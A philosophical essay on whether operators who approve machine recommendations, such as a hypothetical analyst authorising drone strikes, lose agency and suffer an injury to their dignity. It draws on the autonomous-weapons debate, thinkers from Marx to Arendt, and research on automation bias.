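# Human dignity and the loss of agency when people carry out machine decisions

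## The argument and its terms

One argument in the ethics of technology holds that technology can disempower people without removing them, by leaving them to carry out a machine's decision. It holds that this injures their dignity, the worth that everyone has simply as a person. Philosophers and lawyers have developed most of the argument's parts in the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets once somebody has switched them on. Appeals to dignity in that debate mostly concern the people the weapons would kill, whereas this argument starts with the person who presses the button. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In November 2026, they extended the talks through 2028 and left open whether any new rules would bind them, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

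### Thirty seconds to approve

In a hypothetical case, an analyst works in a military operations centre, where software searches drone video and phone traffic for members of an enemy force. A house appears on her screen, with a name, a photograph and a score of 91 out of 100. She has thirty seconds to approve a strike or reject it, and nobody will punish her for rejecting it. She looks at the photograph, sees nothing odd and approves the strike, and an aircraft destroys the house.

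InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* describes a worrying situation in which an operator has hundreds of machine-generated recommendations to deal with and a few seconds to approve each one.

Whether the analyst decided to destroy the house depends on what counts as deciding. It helps to split a decision into stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing among the options and acting. Military planners use a similar scheme, the loop of "observe, orient, decide, act". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that a machine can be more independent at some stages of that loop than at others. One of their examples is a Samsung sentry gun that uses motion detectors to find targets by itself but does not fire by itself.

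In the invented case, the analyst had full control of only the last stage. The software gathered all the information, and she never saw the video it discarded. It also interpreted the information, turning a pattern of calls and movements into a name and a score. It did most of the choosing too, since it selected this house from everything it might have proposed and left her only to approve or reject it.

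Her yes or no matters, because a rejection would have saved the house, but she could use it well only if she knew something about the earlier stages. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, gives a real example from Iraq, where some American units used software to pick the safest routes for convoys. It once recommended a road that the military had earlier classed among the most dangerous in the area, and soldiers died there in an attack. The software rated the road as safe because the data showed no recent attacks there, but this was because convoys had stopped using it when it became too dangerous. Anyone who knew why the road was quiet could have caught the mistake, which was impossible to see from the recommendation alone.

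The four stages are a good way to ask what one particular person contributed, though one might object that they divide up the work too neatly. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) holds that agency in such settings is "distributed" because it arises from the interaction of people and machines, and cannot be understood by looking at either alone. She adds that people make choices throughout the software's development, from its design to the labelling of its data. This seems right, and it matters a good deal for questions of blame, but it does not restore agency to the analyst, who did not make the programmers' choices.

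### Agency, executors and disempowerment

Bode defines human agency as the capacity to decide and act. The argument relies on a slightly stricter definition, the capacity to act on one's own judgment and for one's own reasons. The analyst acts, but she has no reason of her own to destroy this particular house, other than that the software proposed it.

The analyst can be called an executor, meaning a person who performs or authorises an act whose content a machine has fixed, without forming their own judgment on it. The software's proposal is a machine decision, meaning an output that settles what is to be done in a particular case, whether or not a person must still approve it. An executor may be able to refuse. The term describes a person's part in a particular act rather than a job. If the analyst had watched the house for a week, known who lived there, and approved because she agreed,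 she would not have been an executor on that occasion, although the log would show the same approval.

The American delegation to the weapons talks made much the same point in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote. The delegates said an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if all they do is reflexively press a button to approve recommended strikes. The United States had its own reason to make this point, because it wanted "judgment" rather than "control" as the standard for such weapons. The delegates added, correctly, that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation. For example, a commander who decides that a ship should shoot down any incoming missile, and sets a machine to do it, has exercised judgment even if she never sees a missile.

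Technological disempowerment is the loss of a person's effective power to decide, through the way a technology is designed or used. The analyst keeps her formal power, so an organisation chart would still show her as the person who decides. This claim is about individuals at work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the better-known claim that humanity as a whole may slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI systems replace people in them. The executor has not been replaced. A society could have millions of executors and still govern itself, or it could have lost its influence and have no executors because machines had taken over every post.

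"Disempowerment" in this sense only describes a loss of effective power, which is often harmless. People gladly give up such power to machines over thousands of small matters every day. An objection to disempowerment therefore has to appeal to dignity as well.

### What dignity means, and whose it is

Dignity is notoriously hard to define. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) reviews the word's uses and begins with a paradox taken from the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt. People describe the prisoners of concentration camps as robbed of their dignity, yet the same people insist that every prisoner had a dignity equal to anyone else's, which no guard could take away.

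The paradox disappears once we separate two senses of "dignity". In the first sense, dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, and many declarations of human rights rest on it. In the second, it is the treatment that this worth requires, which other people can deny someone. The guards' treatment of the prisoners was so wrong because the prisoners still had the worth that required better treatment. Sharkey also lists the dignity of high rank and that of exceptionally honourable conduct, such as Nelson Mandela's, but neither is at issue here. The complaint about the analyst must concern the second sense, that somebody has arranged her work in a way that does not respect the worth she still has.

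There is also the matter of whose dignity is at stake, and in the debate over weapons people have given at least three answers.

The most common view is that the dignity at stake belongs to the person subject to the decision. *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, defines digital dehumanisation as a process that reduces people to data and then uses the data to make decisions that harm them. By this definition, the man in the house was dehumanised when he was reduced to a score of 91.

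Another view is that machine decisions harm the dignity of the person who acts on them. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* reports that experts at a conference in Vienna in April 2024 warned that algorithmic violence would dehumanise its operators as well as its targets. The fullest statement of this view comes from Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. Saxon, a lawyer, rejects the usual argument about the dignity of the dead. He observes that soldiers have never owed an explanation to the people they lawfully kill, and that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder, by itself, is not an outrage upon personal dignity. He then argues that when people hand machines the responsibility to think through complex, value-laden decisions, they violate the dignity "of the living",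 which includes the soldiers and police officers in charge of using force. One can accept either the argument about the dead or the argument about the living without accepting the other.

The last candidate is humanity as a whole. Those who favour this answer think that letting machines take lives degrades the species, no matter who is present. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey discusses at length, calls such uses of "dignity" inflationary because he thinks only individuals have it. Sharkey finds this a little contentious, and notes that the complaint could instead be about each individual who delegates a decision to kill. If she is right, much of the third answer reduces to the second.

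### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in hand, the argument about the person who acts runs as follows.

1. Anyone who performs a grave act should do so on their own judgment.
2. Some arrangements leave a person the act but not the judgment.
3. Such an arrangement uses the person as an executor.
4. To use a person as an executor in a grave act is contrary to that person's dignity.
5. So, where the act is grave, such an arrangement wrongs the person.

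The conclusion follows from steps 2 to 4, provided that treating people contrary to their dignity wrongs them. Step 1 is only meant to make step 4 believable. The steps need different kinds of support, and much confusion comes from offering the wrong kind for a given step.

**Step 1** is a moral claim, limited by the word "grave". Without that limit, the argument would make autopilots objectionable too. Saxon considers this objection and replies that an autopilot follows mechanical rules, such as keeping to an altitude, which normally require little thought. A weapon that picks its targets has to apply principles that may conflict, and do so in changing circumstances, and the result is death and destruction. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, although many cases, such as a parole decision or a diagnosis, would fall near it.

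People who care only about outcomes will reject step 1 whenever the machine makes fewer fatal mistakes. Saxon grants that leaving decisions with soldiers may in some circumstances lead to more deaths, but he answers, following the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, that dignity must sometimes override even the right to life. The argument does not need such a strong claim. Step 1 requires only that a person's own judgment counts for something, so that taking it away needs a justification, which saved lives might provide.

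**Step 2** is empirical. Showing that thirty seconds is too short, or that a person with a veto will fail to use it, requires evidence about time, workload, training, the information on the screen, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental". The evidence has to concern particular arrangements rather than "AI" in general, because the same screen could easily leave real judgment to an analyst with five cases a day and none to a colleague with five hundred.

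Step 2 also conflicts with a common assumption. Pfaff, who is broadly sympathetic to these systems, writes that people maintain respect for those they affect so long as they "still make the decision to kill or act on the output" of a decision-support system (software that proposes or ranks options for a person to approve). He mentions the two possibilities together, but if step 2 is true, they can be very different, because a person can act on an output without making a real decision.

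**Step 3** is mostly a matter of definition, but the word "uses" adds a substantive claim. If anyone uses the analyst, it is the institution that designed her work, not the software. It may do so because its rules require a human approval and hers is the cheapest available. Establishing this in a real case would require finding out why the person is there. The analyst may also have good grounds for trusting the software. She has then formed a judgment about the software but not about the house, so by the definition above she is still an executor. Whether such a general judgment is enough for a grave act is a moral question, which leads back to step 1.

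**Step 4** is again a moral claim, and it is the hardest step to defend. Step 1 does not establish it. According to Sharkey, a report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation distinguishes arguments based on the agent's duties from those based on the rights of the person attacked. On the first kind of argument, a killing must rest on considered human judgment. But the agent's duty to judge does not imply that the agent is owed the chance to judge, just as a surgeon's duty to stay sober does not make a drunken surgeon the victim. Step 4 requires a reason why the loss of agency injures the executor. Heyns says that officials who pass such decisions to a computer "cease to be moral agents", though others would give a different account of the injury.

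Critics of dignity talk leave some room for step 4. Birnbacher's own short list of what human dignity guarantees includes a minimum of freedom of action and decision, and a right not to be treated merely as a means to other people's ends. But an analyst who runs the rest of her life as she likes may have well over that minimum, even if her shifts consist of pressing a button. Ariadna Pop raised the opposite worry in 2018 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. If dignity rests on the ability to make one's own choices, she wrote, then any force that interferes with human agency is against dignity, and autonomous weapons are not a special case.

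The 2022 paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* also argues that those who want to prohibit autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have not agreed on any property that all such weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. This is a serious problem for a ban aimed at one class of weapon, but less of one for the argument about executors, which was never meant to single out autonomous weapons. If that argument is sound, it also covers the analyst, whose aircraft might have a pilot. The argument still relies on a vague idea of dignity. That vagueness led Sharkey to conclude that autonomous weapons do compromise dignity but that this is not the most compelling reason to ban them.

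Step 5 is a weaker claim than it may seem, because an arrangement can wrong someone and still be the right one to adopt if every alternative is worse. It is also an open question what difference it makes if the analyst volunteered knowing fully what the work involved.

### Degrees of human control

The analyst's position is one of several that a person can have in relation to a weapon. The human-control spectrum runs from weapons that a person aims and fires to weapons that select and attack targets once activated. The phrases in brackets are the usual terms for the person's place in the decision "loop". "Operator" means anyone who approves, supervises or fires the weapon.

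| Position | What the machine does | What the operator settles |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries the weapon and sends back pictures | Which target to attack, whether and when |
| Approval (in the loop) | Finds targets and proposes them | Whether each attack goes ahead |
| Supervision (on the loop) | Finds targets and attacks unless someone intervenes | Whether to stop an attack in the time allowed |
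| Activation only (out of the loop) | Selects and attacks targets by itself once active | Whether to switch the weapon on, and where and when to do so |

The operator decides less in each row than in the one above. With a remotely operated drone, Anews explains, a person may make all the decisions about targets and force. Under supervision, the default switches, and the attack happens if the operator does nothing. In the last row, the person who activates the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

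The table's middle column describes the weapon and its last column describes the operator's authority. Neither shows how the operator reached a view, so the table does not rank how much people judge. A drone pilot may have complete control of the aircraft and fly it to coordinates that a decision-support system produced an hour earlier. She belongs in the top row but may well be an executor. Pfaff makes a similar point about the history of weapons. Crossbows, rifles and artillery each moved soldiers further from the killing, he writes, whereas autonomous and even semi-autonomous weapons can move them away from the *decision* to kill. This is one reason many campaigners demand "meaningful human control" rather than just a human in the loop. Such control requires that people keep enough understanding, time and authority for the use of force to be their decision.

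The argument is harder to apply to the bottom row, where a person activates a weapon and walks away, and the machine carries out its own later decisions. Whether that person is an executor, or has given up judgment in some other way, depends on how much they could foresee when they switched the weapon on. The argument applies most directly to the two middle rows, where a person is present at each attack and the machine has already picked the target.

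## Earlier thinkers on people used as parts of machines

Factory owners put people in a position like the analyst's long before targeting software existed. From the middle of the nineteenth century, writers described work in which one party decides and another carries out the decision, and most of them compared the worker to a part of a machine. But they disagreed considerably about what the worker had lost, who had taken it, and whether to blame the machine or the people who owned and commanded it.

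### Skill and planning

Marx begins his account of the factory in *Capital Volume One* (1867) with two descriptions by Andrew Ure, an admirer of factories. In the first, workers of many kinds tend a system of machines. In the second, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are some of its organs. Marx points out that the workers are in charge of the machinery in the first description but subordinate to it in the second. He thought the first could be true of any large-scale use of machinery, while the second described the way capital used it.

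Marx also explains how workers become subordinate to the machine. A craftsman's skill lies in handling a tool, so when a mechanism takes over the tool, it takes over the skill too, and the worker only has to follow its movements. The ribbon loom, for example, let a boy with no experience set all the shuttles going by moving a rod back and forth. Since the motion no longer comes from the worker, an employer can replace one worker with another without stopping production. Marx calls the worker the "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. He argues that lighter work does not make up for this, because the machine "deprives the work of all interest".

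For Marx, the worker loses skill and the knowledge that goes with it, and capital gains both. He quotes employers reminding their operatives that theirs is "a low species of skilled labour", which almost anyone could learn quickly. He also quotes James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who responded to long strikes by bringing in self-acting tools that a boy could supervise. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose.

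Marx blames the capitalist use of machines, not the machines themselves. He says workers needed time and experience to learn this distinction and attack the way machinery was used. He mocks economists who treated any complaint about the capitalist use of machines as a complaint about machines. He compares their reasoning to that of Dickens's murderer Bill Sikes, who blames the knife for a cut throat and then asks the jury whether we must really abolish knives.

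This is a good reply to the economists, but Marx's own examples make it harder to separate a machine from its use. He says one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 just to give capital weapons against strikes. A machine designed to get rid of skilled workers isn't much like a knife, which is as useful to a cook as to a murderer. The same is true of a screen that gives an analyst thirty seconds, because somebody chose that limit and it is now part of the machine.

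The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor separated planning from doing without new machinery, using a stopwatch and written instructions. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he proposed that managers should gather their workers' knowledge, find the best way of doing each job, and give every worker a task that specified what to do, how to do it and how long to take. His best-known example is a labourer he calls Schmidt, who was loading about 12½ tons of pig iron a day at Bethlehem Steel. Schmidt agreed to lift, walk and rest exactly when he was told, and loaded 47½ tons a day for about 60 per cent more pay. Historians have since shown that Taylor embellished the story, but it still shows clearly what he wanted.

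Taylor knew that workers complained of not being allowed to think or move without interference. He replied that surgeons also learn through detailed instruction, and that nobody thinks this makes them automatons. But a trained surgeon examines the patient and decides what to do, whereas Schmidt was told even when to sit down.

Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, wrote the classic criticism of Taylor in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that because people can plan before they act, one person can make the plan and another can carry it out. He called this the separation of conception from execution. In Taylor's system, managers gather the workers' knowledge in a planning department and use their monopoly of it to control each step of the work. Braverman blamed the managers and the owners they served, who wanted cheap, obedient labour, and he thought they would choose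 machines that served those aims.

Some sociologists objected that Braverman had mistaken Taylor's plans for what happened in workshops. Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine factory in the 1970s, described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) how operators still used a good deal of cunning and discretion to meet their quotas. Step 2 of the argument is that some arrangements leave a person to carry out an action without exercising judgment. An organisation's official procedure cannot establish this, because people may exercise judgment in ways the procedure doesn't mention.

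Of all these figures, Braverman's worker is most like the executor, but their losses differ in an important way. Schmidt lost control over *how* to load the iron, and he had never had a say in whether anybody should load it. The analyst loses her say in whether to destroy a house. The loss of craft skill is therefore at best an analogy for her loss, although philosophers have since asked whether moral skill can decay in the same way.

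### Thought and attention

Simone Weil, a French philosopher, took leave from teaching and worked in three factories in and around Paris between December 1934 and August 1935. She had never had the skills that Marx's craftsmen lost, and in a letter to her friend Albertine Thévenon she identified two other causes of harm, speed and orders. She had to repeat her movements faster than she could think, and at any moment a foreman might give her an order she would have to accept in silence.

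Her mind could not wander either, because a moment's inattention might spoil the pieces or injure her hand. The work took all of her attention and gave her nothing to think about. This account of the harm is more exact than Marx's, and it fits a person who approves hundreds of recommendations in a shift fairly well. That person has to look at each case, but no case lasts long enough for her to finish a thought.

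Weil told Thévenon that within a few weeks this experience had destroyed her sense of her own dignity. She had believed that this sense came from within, but discovered that it depended on how other people treated her. She was most surprised that the constraint made her docile instead of rebellious.

I would be a mistake to take this as proof that losing the decision injures dignity.

Weil lost a feeling, which people can lose without being wronged and keep even when they are. She was also exhausted, badly paid and often in pain from headaches, so readers cannot tell from her account which effects came from being unable to think. An analyst with a comfortable desk job shares only part of her situation.

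Weil spread the blame more widely than Marx. In an essay she finished just before she went to work in factories, she argued that a change of owner would not free the workers, because a state-owned plant would still divide those who command from those who obey. She later wanted engineers to consider the worker's mind when they designed machines, which they had hardly thought of doing.

### Becoming an element

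Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a person as part of a machine. During the Second World War he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Because a gunner aimed the gun, they had to describe the gunner and the equipment as a single system. Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and he refused further military work after the war.

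In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against "this inhuman use of human beings", by which he meant their use in organisations where all the orders come from above and nothing goes back up. If an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it hardly matters that they are made of flesh and blood, because anything used as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine".

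This would be false as a claim about people's worth, for the same reason that the guards could not take away the prisoners' worth, but it is much more plausible as a claim about function. If an operator approves every recommendation, the system behaves just as it would if a wire connected the software to the weapon. On Wiener's account, she has lost her standing as a responsible human being within the organisation. The machine she is part of need not contain a computer, since he counted armies, corporations and government bureaus as machines too.

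Wiener also warned that anyone who hands a decision to a machine, and the responsibility with it, will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind". A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. The convoy software in Iraq made this kind of mistake when it treated a road without recent attacks as safe. A machine that can learn will not necessarily make the decisions we would have made.

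Wiener had military uses in mind. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations and found the best move, and Wiener told his readers to take this seriously. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use the machines to control everybody else, not that the machines would seize power themselves. The blame therefore falls on those who use the machines and those who trust them without examining how they work. In the case of the house, that points mainly to the commanders who adopted the software and made the analyst an element of the machine.

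### Guilt, and nobody to answer

Wiener worried about people who try to get rid of their responsibility, while the Austrian-based philosopher Günther Anders was more interested in people who cannot get rid of it even though they decided very little. On 3 June 1959, Anders introduced himself to Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force major who was a patient in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas (Anders, 1959, *Guenther Anders on the consequences of a technologically fully integrated world*). Eatherly had flown ahead to Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 to check the weather. He reported little cloud and advised bombing the primary target, and another crew dropped the bomb. *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1961) contains their letters and a preface by Bertrand Russell.

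Anders believed that what had happened to Eatherly could happen to anyone. Carolyn Taratko recounts on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas* that he thought vast and complicated technology could make people "guiltlessly guilty", because their routine work sets off a chain of events whose end they cannot see. Anders had already argued in *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* (1956) that people can now produce far more than they can imagine. Such workers lose the ability to grasp their own acts, and they would lose it even if they were skilled, well rested and free to think.

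When the worker loses this ability, nobody else gains it, whereas in Marx's account the worker's lost skill passes to the capitalist. Anders also blamed technology itself much more than Marx did. He thought that devices shape the people who live with them, whoever owns them, so he rejected the idea that they are neutral means which people can use well or badly.

Anders's most interesting claim is that the public wronged Eatherly by treating him as innocent. In a passage quoted in The Spectator (1962), he tells Eatherly that no decent person could bear to be so guilty "and yet to be publicly classified as innocent". On this view, it is no kindness to tell someone that he was only a small part of the operation, because it denies that he did anything. Like Wiener, Anders is complaining about a person's standing, but the wrong he describes comes after the act, when the public refuses to treat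 the person as someone who can answer for it.

Eatherly is a shaky example. The Spectator's article was titled "The myth of Major Eatherly", and the journalist William Bradford Huie argued in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) that the story of his remorse was largely a legend. He also wasn't strictly an executor, because he made his own judgment about the weather, and his superiors had settled the rest without any machine. Anders's part in the correspondence is awkward too. He suggested that Eatherly send a message to the people of Japan, and when the reply passed over the idea, Anders offered to send one in Eatherly's name and proposed the words, which Eatherly would only have had to approve.

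In a 1961 letter to President Kennedy, Anders contrasted Eatherly with Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust who was about to stand trial in Jerusalem. Eichmann claimed to have been a mere part of the machinery. Eatherly could have claimed the same but did not. Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), accepted that bureaucracies tend to turn people into cogs but denied that this was an excuse. In a 1964 lecture, she argued that because a court tries a person, it can ask the defendant why he became a cog and why he went on being one.

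Arendt's idea of "rule by Nobody" is about a different loss, one suffered by the people subject to a bureaucracy. In *On Violence* (1970), she describes bureaucracy as an intricate system of offices in which no individual or group can be held responsible. She considered it the most tyrannical form of rule because nobody is left to answer for what is done. If the family of the man in the house asked who had decided to kill him, the analyst could point to the software's score, the programmers to the commander who adopted the software, and the commander to the analyst's approval. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz have made a related argument about targeting software and systematic killing.

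Arendt blames the form of administration, which can exist without machines. Marx would probably have been suspicious of the word "Nobody". People can have power over a decision even when no one answers for it. Someone paid for the software and someone decided how many cases an analyst should handle, and an investigator with access to the contracts and orders could find out who.

### One remedy would not satisfy them all

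Improving the analyst's job would answer some of these thinkers' objections but not others. Giving her twenty minutes for each case instead of thirty seconds would meet much of Weil's complaint, but Braverman would still object if only the software's designers understood how it ranked the houses. Training her to question the ranking would help with that and provide some of the upward communication Wiener wanted. Anders could still object that she has no real idea of what happens inside the house when the bomb lands.

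If the law made a named commander answer for every strike, the family would have somebody to question, but the analyst would be as much an element of the machine as before. If the analysts collectively owned the software, they might still choose to work too fast to think. Evidence of one of these losses is not evidence of the others, so a gap in responsibility does not by itself show that anybody has injured the analyst's dignity.

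### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) brings together several of these complaints as matters of dignity. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. Because of the shared date, readers may see artificial intelligence as a successor to the factory.

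The older letter condemned employers who used people as things for the sake of gain. It added that nobody may consent to treatment that defeats the purpose of their existence, because their dignity is not theirs to give away. If that is right, the analyst's volunteering does not make the treatment any less wrong. John Paul II extended the argument in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), objecting to centrally planned systems that make a worker feel like a cog in a huge machine moved from above. Like Weil, he did not think changing the owner would be enough.

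Paragraph 180 of *Magnifica Humanitas* deals with the reduction of the person to data, a cog or a commodity. The commodity is familiar from Marx and the cog from Wiener, while the reference to data is closer to what Stop Killer Robots calls digital dehumanisation. Including data adds to the older criticism, which was mainly about the person doing the work. The man whom the software reduced to a score and the analyst whom the institution reduced to giving approval can then be said to have suffered the same kind of wrong.

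The encyclical discusses weapons in paragraphs 182 and 183 and again from about paragraph 197. Leo's predecessor, Francis, had already told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over the choices that artificial intelligence makes.

Catholic teaching holds that such a reduction is wrong because God created every person in his image. Marx and Wiener offer no explanation as definite, but this one will only persuade people who share the belief, and anyone else needs another reason to accept step 4. The word "reduction" also needs justifying, because an institution can handle people as data without reducing them to it. A payroll office handles employees as data every month, but other people in the organisation still treat them as colleagues. To show that an institution has reduced the analyst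 to a cog, one would have to show that it needed only her approval and had no use for her judgment about the house.

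## How a person who may refuse a machine's output stops deciding

An institution can stop needing a person's judgment while leaving her the right to refuse. The analyst in the military operations centre may reject any house the software proposes. To reject the right ones, she has to know what is happening at the house and why the software picked it, and be able to tell a fighter's house from anybody else's. She also needs enough time, and rejecting a house has to be about as easy for her as approving it. She can lose any of these conditions and still be allowed to refuse.

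### The machine chooses what she sees

The analyst sees only the houses her software proposes, and none of the video it discarded. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, describes a similar arrangement in ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles. Its algorithms sift the sensor data and give the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The army stresses that the machine cannot pull the trigger. Schwarz replies that the ethical difficulty lies in this mundane work of selection as well as in the killing.

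The analyst can still reject what is on the list, but only for reasons she can see. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the aid did not flag. A veto can prevent only errors of commission. Suppose the video showed children leaving for school each morning, but the software left that out because it was searching for men with phones. Everything on the analyst's screen would be true, and having thirty minutes to review it instead of thirty seconds would not make her less likely to approve the strike.

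To recover this part of the decision, the analyst would need the raw video and the authority to ask for more. People who gather the evidence themselves have a surprising amount of influence over a machine's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients with an AI-assisted ultrasound system. The model's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on who did the scanning, since the choice of view and the pressure on the probe can change what the model receives. This influence did not improve the final recommendations, of which 69.8 per cent were right before the AI's advice and 69.2 per cent after it. But unlike the analyst, the operators had taken part in the decision before anything reached the screen.

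### Its reasons stay hidden

Even with all the video, the analyst would not know why the house scored 91. Schwarz notes that people can specify the result they want from a neural network but cannot necessarily follow how it gets there. The analyst can therefore only compare the output with what she already knows or go by the software's past record.

Comparison works well when the mistake is absurd. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for artificial intelligence, recalls in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a cashier once told his mother that a paperback cost over a thousand dollars, and just pointed to the monitor when she objected. She caught the error because everybody knows roughly what a paperback costs, but nobody has a similar sense of what a house should score. Hawkins adds that the person working with a machine's output rarely has enough expertise to audit it.

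Evidence is mixed on whether making the software explain its output would remedy this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. *Trusting the Tool* helps to reconcile these findings, reporting that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. If the software explained that the man had phoned a known commander four times, this would help an analyst who could open the call records, but without access to them the analyst would have to take the explanation on trust too.

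### Cases arrive too fast

At thirty seconds a case, the analyst gets through 960 cases in an eight-hour shift. If examining a house properly takes ten minutes, she has time for only 48, and none for the other 912. She can still catch a glaring mistake, such as a photograph of a hospital. She can also exercise real judgment in choosing which cases to examine properly, although the software's score will probably influence her choice.

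*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, reports that findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people defer more to a machine, and that the effect may depend on the task. The conflict matters less for the analyst, because automation bias concerns what people do when they have a chance to check, and at 960 cases a shift she mostly has none. Even with very little automation bias, she could still approve houses she has not judged.

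Fewer cases or more analysts would fix the problem, but institutions often buy the software for speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a cell in the Iraq war that had needed over two thousand support staff. Many of those staff presumably did work that people no longer need to do, but an army that wanted people to examine each target as closely as before would have to bring a good number of them back.

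### Refusing takes more work than approving

Nobody punishes the analyst for rejecting a house, but much smaller burdens can still influence her. Suppose approving takes one click, while rejecting opens a form that asks for her reasons and takes four minutes to fill in. Each rejection then takes the time she needs for eight other cases. She can still refuse when she is confident and can say why, but she will tend to approve when she has only a vague doubt, the kind an experienced person often has before she can put it into words.

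The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. Labelling data is dull work with little at stake, and people might be more careful when deciding on a bombing. But the analyst's work is also repetitive, and the effect appeared in the experiment without any threats.

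Fear of blame can also lead people to accept a machine's output. Hawkins points out that a commander may overrule the machine and suffer unexpected casualties, or follow it and find that it was wrong. Overruling it probably carries the greater risk of blame, though Hawkins presents the two risks as matching. A commander who overrules an approved system can't share the blame for a mistake with the people who approved it.

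Default settings also affect whether a person decides. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The system had misidentified aircraft, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

An institution could treat acceptance and refusal equally by requiring a reason for both or for neither. If its procedures instead require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the result to the organisation's decisions rather than to the operator's bias. This is relevant to whether the institution *uses* the analyst as an executor, because making refusal harder gives some indication of which answer it wants from her.

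### The skill of judging unaided fades

People learn to judge houses by judging them and finding out whether they were right. An analyst who spends a year approving recommendations gets little of this practice. After that year, she might still not know what to look for, even with the video, the reasons for the recommendations, plenty of time and an easy way to reject them.

A reliable machine may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, since someone who sees one mistake in a thousand cases has little reason to expect another and hardly any experience of what one looks like.

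People can also learn a machine's mistakes by using it. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. In one experiment, the errors did not decline in the unassisted phase, and the bias also spread to ambiguous images. These were short laboratory tasks, so they do not show that years of approving recommendations would impair an expert's judgment. They do suggest that more time or information would not help reviewers who have picked up the software's bias, because they would sincerely agree with its mistakes.

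Regular unaided work, with feedback on the results, should maintain the skill. Restoring a lost skill is much harder. An institution could change the reject form in an afternoon, but retraining an analyst takes months and requires someone who can still teach her.

### Three reviewers of the same software

It would help to know from the records whether a reviewer is still deciding. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each go through all 1,000. The first works carefully, the second hurries, and the third rejects a tenth of them at random by rolling a ten-sided die for each case.

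| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 100) | Right ones rejected (of 900) | Share of outputs changed | Difference between rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Hurried | 5 | 9 | 1.4% | 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 |
| Random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |

The share of outputs changed is the easiest figure to get, because an institution only has to count the rejections in its log. But the careful reviewer and the one who rolls a die get almost the same result on this measure, so an official could cite either as proof that the humans in the loop were doing their job.

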